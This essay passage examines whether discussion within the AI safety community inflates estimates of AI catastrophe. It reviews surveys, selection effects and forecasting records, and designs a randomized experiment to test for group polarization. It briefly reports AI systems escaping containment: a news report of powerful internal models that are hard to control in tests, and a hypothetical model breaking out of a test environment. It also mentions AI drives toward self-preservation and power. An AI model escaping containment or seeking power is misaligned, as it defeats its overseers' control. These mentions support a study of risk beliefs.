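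The answer format may have mattered too. The 2020 survey offered a list of probabilities with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal. Respondents to the 2021 survey gave their own number. Its organiser, Rob Bensinger of MIRI, suggested that respondents who knew how worried he was might have given higher answers. The surveys also went to different organisations, with OpenAI and DeepMind included in 2021 and more small research groups in 2020.

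The 2026 figure is even harder to compare. The question didn't mention AI, so someone could answer 25% while worrying mainly about nuclear war. The figure covers only the 59 people who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, some of whom had read other attendees' memos before answering. Nobody can tell from this whether the community has become more worried since 2020 or less worried since 2021.

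Small changes in wording can change people's estimates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, randomly gave AI researchers different versions of the extinction question. Researchers who estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5%. Those who estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would do so gave a median of 10%, even though the second outcome is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely. Since a change of phrase can double a median, a difference of that size between two surveys is weak evidence that their respondents disagree.

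The AI researchers are the only group in the table that answered the same question twice, and their estimates hardly moved. On the "inability to control" version, the median stayed at 10% and the mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. The share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 round surveyed researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave answers similar to those from the other four. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

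The nearest thing to a repeat survey of the safety community is respondents' memory of their earlier views. In the 2020 survey, 69% said they had lowered their estimate of one scenario since their first year in the field: a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world, as in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This counts against the view that years of discussion inevitably make people more afraid of the scenarios they hear about most. But people remember their old opinions badly, and these respondents may have shifted their worry to other scenarios without becoming less worried overall.

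### A rise with no changed minds

Suppose a community has 100 members whose estimates average 10%. Over a few years, 20 members who average 3% leave and 40 people who average 30% join. Even if nobody changes their mind, the average rises to 17.8% (100 × 10% − 20 × 3% + 40 × 30%, divided by the 120 people now in the community).

Most of this rise comes from the newcomers. The departures alone would have raised the average only to 11.75%.

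Recruitment can also hide a real shift. If all 100 original members raise their estimates from 10% to 15% after talking to each other, and 100 newcomers arrive with an average of 5%, the community's average is still 10%. This could easily happen in a growing field, since the first people to work on a strange new risk are likely to be unusually worried about it. A flat trend would be weak evidence that members hadn't polarized.

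Selection could account for the whole gap between the safety community and other AI researchers. On the question in the table, the middle half of the 2023 researchers' answers spanned 19 percentage points, so the most worried quarter must have given at least 19%. If the safety community recruited only from that quarter, its median would be 19% or more before anyone attended a meeting. This doesn't show that the community does recruit this way, but selection alone could explain a median of 25% at a summit on existential risk.

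The Harvard book talk shows how strong selection can be. Kestin and Soares reused a question from two earlier polls, which asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed in 2024, as had 70% of US voters in 2023. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, and the talk added only three points. The later date may explain some of the gap between the audience and the polls, but choosing to attend such a talk predicts a person's opinion far better than having heard it does.

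Comparing people who know a lot about AI risk with people who don't has the same problem. Grace and colleagues found a median extinction estimate of 9% among AI researchers who had thought about the question a lot, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. As Grace and colleagues warn, the first group may have become more worried by thinking about the question, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

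Respondents to the 2023 survey were also self-selected, since 85% of the AI researchers invited didn't take part. AI Impacts thinks people from the safety community were probably keener to answer, but were too few to affect the results much. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end. The median among respondents who had thought little about the subject was 5%, which also makes it unlikely that people strongly worried about AI produced the headline figure, though nobody knows what the nonrespondents think.

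Surveying the same people repeatedly removes the effect of new recruits, as long as those who drop out are similar to those who stay. *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of experts designed to do this for forecasts about AI. But even a perfect panel would not separate the effect of discussion from that of new evidence, because its members would also see the many developments in AI between surveys.

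### Everyone saw the same news

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers. In 2022, the researchers forecast an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, they moved that date to 2047, but their estimates of the chance of extinction had not changed.

So news of faster progress doesn't automatically make people more worried, and it can reasonably affect them differently depending on what they already believe. A person who thinks nobody knows how to control very powerful AI should become more worried on learning that it will arrive sooner, because there is less time to find out, while a person who thinks it will be easy to control can simply expect the benefits sooner. Even if someone had found that the safety community's estimates doubled over the same period, that wouldn't by itself show that discussion caused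 the increase.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts and mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risk is overstated, agrees with Roman Yampolskiy about the present state of the technology and about how bad extinction would be, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. A new test result could change one man's estimate of the risk a lot and the other's not at all, without any discussion.

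The 2022 forecasting tournament provides a check on how well people anticipated the news. Four of its questions that had resolved by mid-2025 were about AI's performance on academic tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
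| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so more. On each of the four tests, the experts had given the actual result between two and four times as much probability as superforecasters had. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but that overstates the evidence because the tests are far from independent. All four results reflect the fact that language models improved faster than either group expected.

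The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the groups about equally accurate, and neither group's forecasts were better than one that extended the current trend.

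Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to people's beliefs about long-run risk. This is a limited test, because the score combined questions about AI with questions about topics such as carbon capture, and someone could be much better at answering one kind than the other.

The underestimates make group polarization harder to detect. People who have become more worried since 2022 may be correcting a mistake that the tournament has now documented. A survey comparing answers from 2022 and 2026 would not separate that correction from any effect of discussion.

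### November 2026

The problem is especially bad in late 2026, when alarming evidence and alarmed discussion arrived within days of each other.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

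A small group of colleagues who already expected rapid AI progress moved further in that direction together. Group polarization could produce this pattern, but so could several competent people looking at the same strong evidence. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, which, if correct, would be a good reason to move a forecast earlier. The update also concerns when powerful AI will arrive, and a person can change that date without changing their estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe.

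Ten days later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour. The best public systems now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and METR finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Both groups had been watching the same systems improve, although the AI Futures Project can't have been reacting to this report.

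METR's result makes it more plausible that the forecasters changed their estimates for good reasons, but it doesn't show that they changed them by the right amount. People who spend much of their time discussing AI timelines could respond to real evidence and still overshoot.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

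These employees have evidence that outsiders lack, but they also discuss it with their colleagues. A researcher who watches a model break out of a test environment will probably have talked about it with the rest of the team within hours. If an anonymous poll later that day found that the whole team had become more worried, it couldn't show how much of the change came from the incident and how much from the discussion. The word "many" also doesn't give a percentage, and there is no earlier measurement to compare it with. Staff who talk to reporters may be more worried than those who don't. And if the most worried employees resign, the average estimate inside the companies could fall even as the evidence becomes more alarming.

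### Are the other estimates too low?

Critics of the AI safety community usually try to explain why its researchers give high estimates of AI catastrophe, but rarely why everyone else's are lower. Perhaps other people give low estimates because they haven't heard the arguments, or because they mostly discuss AI with people who aren't worried.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of the first possibility. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and about 10% of them replied, giving him 111 responses. He asked how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk, on a five-point scale. (Despite the title, the results concern agreement with these statements, not probabilities of doom.)

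Many of the experts didn't know basic AI safety terms. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves and gain power. Those who knew less were less concerned. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

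Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. He may be right about some sceptics, especially those who think switching the system off is a complete answer. But knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, so most of the variation in opinion was unrelated to this knowledge.

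People can also accept much of an argument without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Someone who does know the term has probably spent time around the AI safety community. We would therefore expect Field's correlation whether people learned good arguments, were polarized by discussion, or were already worried and went looking for something to read. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme that also supported the study.

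He also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence. Participants read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to establish an effect. If people gave low estimates only because they didn't know the arguments, one might expect a well-written summary to raise concern more. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached this stage.

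The newcomers at the Harvard talk responded much more than people who had already heard a lot about the subject, which supports the idea that unfamiliarity holds estimates down. But by the end, the newcomers also tended to give higher estimates than the experienced listeners. If a first encounter with the arguments permanently raised people's estimates, the experienced listeners should have been at least as worried. Perhaps the first impression fades, or perhaps people who keep reading also find the counterarguments. The experienced listeners might also have been less worried to begin with.

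Unfamiliarity with the other side's case can't explain why the most committed sceptics remain sceptical. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration understood that case well, yet their median estimate barely changed.

Discussion among people who aren't worried may have contributed to the small fall in the superforecasters' median during the tournament. Their larger underestimates of AI progress are a reason to suspect that they were too confident about AI, though a wrong forecast about a mathematics test doesn't show that their extinction forecasts were wrong. A machine learning department where everyone finds talk of doom slightly embarrassing could also lower its members' estimates, and critics would be much less likely to call that groupthink. None of these surveys reports whom respondents talk to about AI, so they can't show whether the sceptics' conversations are any less one-sided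 than the worriers'.

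## What study could show whether discussion raises the estimates?

The most convincing study would randomly assign some people to discuss AI risk and others to read about it alone. Both groups would come from the same pool of volunteers and see the same news, so if the discussion group ended up with higher estimates, neither recruitment nor a new AI model could explain the difference. Showing that the higher estimates are wrong would take different evidence, which for AI catastrophe will probably always be indirect.

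### The experiment

Researchers would recruit newcomers to AI safety and people who already work in the field, and ask each for a private estimate. Anyone at 10% or above would count as worried. The researchers would also recruit sceptics, at 1% or below, and leave out everyone in between so that the like-minded groups really are like-minded. All participants would read the same short briefing. The researchers would then randomly assign the worried participants to one of four conditions ("arms"), randomising newcomers and people already in the field separately.

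| Arm | What participants do for the next two hours |
|---|---|
| Reading alone | Read more about AI risk and make notes |
| Like-minded | Talk in groups of six worried people |
| Mixed | Talk in groups of three worried people and three sceptics |
| Like-minded with a list | Talk in groups of six worried people, working through a balanced list of arguments |

The comparison between the like-minded groups and the solitary readers matters most, because it shows what discussion adds. The readers need to spend as long on the subject as the groups do, so their passages would have to be longer than Field's. Otherwise, a long conversation could have more effect just by making people think about AI for longer.

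The mixed groups would show whether a group's membership affects how its estimates shift. The balanced list would test whether supplying missing arguments prevents a shift, much as *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions* tested the effect of discussion rules.

Sceptics would go through the same four arms, despite the added cost, because only their results can show whether a rise among worried people comes from polarization or just from the advantage that alarming arguments may have in any discussion.

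Participants would give private estimates before the session, just after it and six months later, and the researchers would analyse these as log-odds. They would type in a number instead of choosing a range, because the ranges near the middle of the Harvard poll by Kestin and Soares were 20 points wide, so someone who went from 41% to 59% would have counted as unchanged. That poll also had 40 people who answered only beforehand and 24 who answered only afterwards, which is a good reason to pay participants for finishing.

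The question needs a precise definition of catastrophe, or people may change their answers because the discussion changed their idea of what counts. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It also asked for separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, which would be useful here. Suppose someone puts the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it's rapid, and thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress. Her overall estimate is 4%. If a discussion convinces her that the chance of rapid progress is 75%, her overall estimate doubles to 8%, even though her separate estimates for slow and rapid progress haven't changed.

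After everyone has answered privately, half the members of each group would give another estimate to be published under their names, and the other half would give another anonymous estimate. Comparing the two halves would measure the effect of being named without influencing the private answers.

The researchers should publish their predictions in advance. Polarization would mean that estimates rise among the worried participants and fall among the sceptics. The researchers should also say how they will treat answers of exactly 0%.

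### How many people it needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two arms, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If participants didn't influence each other, the number needed in each arm would be

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 174.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. People who have just talked to each other tend to give similar answers, so six members of one group provide less information than six strangers. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation between its members' answers. With groups of six and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.5, so each discussion arm needs about 261 people, or 44 groups.

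The change in the odds that corresponds to 0.3 standard deviations depends on how much people disagree. If the worried participants' log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.6, which is only a guess, the experiment could detect a rise in the odds of about 50%, such as from a probability of 20% to 27%. Detecting a 29% rise in the odds, as at the Harvard talk, would take about 690 people in each arm. Sceptics' answers probably vary more, since "below 1%" includes one in a million. If their standard deviation is 1.2, the experiment would reliably detect a change only if the odds shifted by a factor of at least 2.3.

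The correlation of 0.1 is also a guess, and it could be too low, because discussion often makes a group's members converge. At 0.3, each arm would need 73 groups.

Each mixed group contains only three people from each side, so it takes 70 of them to provide enough worried people, compared with 44 like-minded groups. The same 70 groups also provide enough sceptics. Solitary readers don't influence each other, so fewer of them are enough. The full experiment would look like this:

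| Arm | Worried people | Sceptics | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 175 | 175 | None |
| Like-minded | 264 | 264 | 88 |
| Mixed | 210 | 210 | 70 |
| Like-minded with a list | 264 | 264 | 88 |
| Total | 913 | 913 | 246 |

If a fifth of the participants drop out before the last survey, the study would need to start with about 2,300 people. A smaller version could still answer the main question, because most of the spread in people's final answers comes from where they started, and the researchers can adjust for that. Comparing like-minded groups with solitary readers would take 25 groups and 63 readers, a total of 213 worried people, if first and final answers have a correlation of 0.8.

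Even that may be too many established researchers, since the 2020 and 2021 surveys of people working on AI risk got only 75 and 44 replies. Newcomers would probably have to make up most of the sample, so the results for established researchers would be much less precise. A broader group of specialists is easier to recruit. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 AI experts for a study with three rounds of questions.

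Sceptics may be the hardest to recruit. The organisers of the Turku immigration experiment wrote to 12,000 people and ended up with 207 participants (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013, *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*). They offered each participant a gift certificate worth 90 euros. Of the 183 opponents of immigration they invited to the event, 86 came. People who think AI doom is silly may be just as reluctant to spend an afternoon discussing it. If the researchers assign people to arms only after they arrive, no-shows at least can't make the arms differ.

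### What the results would mean

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Compared with solitary readers, worried groups rise and sceptical groups fall | Group polarization on both sides |
| Worried and sceptical groups both rise | Alarming arguments have an advantage in discussion |
| Like-minded groups end up close to the readers | Little or no polarization from one discussion |
| Worried groups rise, but not if they have the balanced list | Missing arguments caused much of the shift |
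| Worried groups rise, then return to the readers' level within six months | One conversation has no lasting effect |

The first result would be strong evidence that discussion can polarize estimates of AI risk. It would not show that discussion produced people's current estimates, because they may have held them before joining the community.

A difference near zero would be limited evidence against the critics. With the full sample, the margin of error would be about 0.2 standard deviations, so for the worried participants, such a result would rule out a rise of more than about a third in the odds from a single discussion. The experiment would miss a 5% rise per discussion, but 20 such discussions would multiply the odds by 2.7. Some of the newcomers' groups should therefore meet every week for two months, so that the researchers can see whether the shifts add up or level off.

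Paid strangers are also a poor substitute for colleagues who decide whether to hire you, so the experiment could find no effect even if social pressure inside AI safety organisations is strong.

### Cheaper tests of whether estimates move

Fellowships that train people in AI safety could run the experiment in a natural setting. Suppose a fellowship has room for 20 people and gets 40 applicants a year whom the selectors can't rank with any confidence. It could choose the 20 by lottery, then ask all 40 for their estimates a year later. With the same adjustment for first answers, four years of lotteries would provide enough people, though it would take somewhat longer if the fellows strongly influence each other. A fellowship that doesn't want a lottery could compare the applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, who should be fairly similar.

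If the accepted applicants' estimates rise more than the rejected applicants' do, something about the fellowship raised them. If both groups change by the same amount, that counts against the idea that joining the community makes people more worried, unless the rejected applicants joined it some other way. But this test can't separate the effect of discussion from the effects of the reading list, the mentors or the prospect of a job. An outside researcher should collect the first estimates and keep them from the people who choose the fellows, because applicants may otherwise give whatever number they think will get them in.

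An even cheaper experiment would vary the answers people see in an online survey. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Researchers could show half of the worried experts answers from other worried people, and the other half a mixture. If the first half became more worried than the second, that would show that seeing only worried people's answers affects estimates even when nobody meets. Researchers would need a third group of experts, who saw no answers, to tell whether the one-sided answers raised estimates or the mixed ones lowered them. If they found no difference, they would learn little about the effect of live conversation.

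Repeated surveys could cover much longer periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same experts repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel already does this, with monthly questions planned until 2028. Testing for polarization would also require asking panelists whom they talk to about AI.

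The study would also need to follow people who leave the community. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study of museum workers' attitudes to AI, started with 23 people in 2023 and had 19 left in 2026. Those who left included one of the most resistant participants, and the researchers warn that such departures may have made the remaining group look less resistant. They also point out that interviewing people about AI every year may itself make them pay more attention to it.

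A panel study would support polarization if people's estimates rose after they joined the community, and rose faster than those of similar people who followed the same news but didn't join. If the community's average rose while existing members' estimates stayed flat, recruitment would better explain the increase. Even a good panel study can't rule out that people join because they are already becoming more worried.

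### Was the shift a mistake?

If discussion does raise estimates, researchers could use transcripts of the experiment's groups to check whether members had good reasons to change theirs. Before the session, each participant would list the arguments they already knew. Coders who don't know how anyone's estimate changed could then compare the transcripts with these lists to identify which arguments were new to each listener.

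If estimates shift more when people hear more distinct new arguments, that looks like learning. If they shift just as much after people hear the same argument five times, the group is probably counting the same evidence more than once. Transcripts can't show whether an argument is true. They also leave out objections people kept to themselves, so the researchers should ask about those privately afterwards.

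Another test is to ask questions whose answers will be known fairly soon. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime. The FBI's total for 2025 was nearly $21 billion. The median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The survey also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2030.

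Questions like these need careful wording. Soon after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because the models had already been released.

Participants in every arm would answer such questions before and after the session. If the worried groups' forecasts of AI harms became less accurate than the solitary readers', that would suggest discussion makes people overestimate the risk. If they became more accurate, that would count against the view that discussion had merely made the groups more alarmed.

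The study would need many questions. Suppose a group raises its estimate of some event from 20% to 30%, and 30% is right. The event still won't happen 70% of the time, and the change will then look like a mistake. The questions also need to cover different subjects. AI systems beat expectations on all four academic tests in the 2022 tournament, so a group that had merely become more excited about AI would have appeared to improve its forecasts. The study should score questions about harm separately from questions about technical progress.

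Even a clear result might not apply to estimates of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives one reason to expect this. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because future accidents will resemble past ones, but there is no obviously correct set of past events to compare with an AI catastrophe.

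*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes linking short-run and long-run questions through "conditional trees". In its example, forecasters first estimate how likely AI is to become good at software engineering by 2030. They then estimate the chance of very fast economic growth by 2045 and of an AI catastrophe by 2070, both if AI reaches that level by 2030 and if it doesn't. A useful first question is one whose answer would change the later estimates a lot, unlike whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series.

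Trees like this would allow a check that doesn't require knowing the true risk. Suppose a newcomer says that her estimate will be 30% if AI passes some test by 2028 and 10% if it fails. AI fails the test, but after two years among worried colleagues she says 25%. She may have learned something else, but she should be able to say what it was. If many people in the community drifted upward like this and people outside it didn't, that would be decent evidence that the community's estimates were rising without good reason. If members mostly ended up where they had said they would, that would be evidence against such a drift, though their original conditional estimates could still have been wrong.

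### Rewarding honest forecasts

Researchers usually reward forecasters for accuracy so that they try harder and say what they really think. The choice of scoring rule matters when probabilities are small. The popular Brier score is based on the square of the error. On the version that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), a forecaster who gives an event a 0.1% chance scores 1.996 if it happens, and one who gives it a 1% chance scores 1.960. The scores are nearly the same, though the second forecaster thought the event ten times as likely. The three researchers recommend a logarithmic score instead, which gives these forecasters −6.9 and −4.6 (higher is better). It gives minus infinity to anyone who called the event impossible.

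They argue that forecasters should report what they believe and leave governments to decide how cautious to be, so they reject punishing underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. Participants in the experiment should also report what they believe, because someone who exaggerates to be safe could look like someone whom discussion had polarized.

Forecasts about 2100 cannot yet be scored against outcomes, so the 2022 tournament rewarded people for guessing other people's forecasts. In this method, called reciprocal scoring, people try to predict the median forecast of another group of good forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested it on short-run questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to receive prizes for matching the real outcomes, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters,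 or no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, people trying to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as those trying to match reality, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's uncertainty, matching the superforecasters worked slightly less well.

This is encouraging, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the test differed from true reciprocal scoring, in which the two groups predict each other. The participants were also trying to match the estimates of people with a record of accuracy, and nobody has such a record on extinction.

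Reciprocal scoring would be a bad way to reward the catastrophe estimates in this experiment, because it would pay participants to follow the crowd when the researchers are trying to measure whether they do so. A participant who thinks everyone else is too worried would earn more by giving an estimate she believes is too high. She would also earn more by ignoring evidence that only she has seen, which is a serious problem for participants who work inside AI companies.

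*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a test of another method, surrogate scoring, which uses everyone's predictions on many questions to estimate a stand-in for the truth. Surrogate scoring wouldn't help much if the whole community shared an error, since the stand-in could contain the same error.

It would be safer to pay people a flat fee for their catastrophe estimates, reward accuracy only on questions whose answers can be checked, and ask separately what they think other participants will say. The last question would show whether people misjudge how worried their colleagues are, as long as nobody mistakes the answers for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute once made that mistake after asking its panel what share of the panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.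 It corrected the error after readers pointed it out, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.
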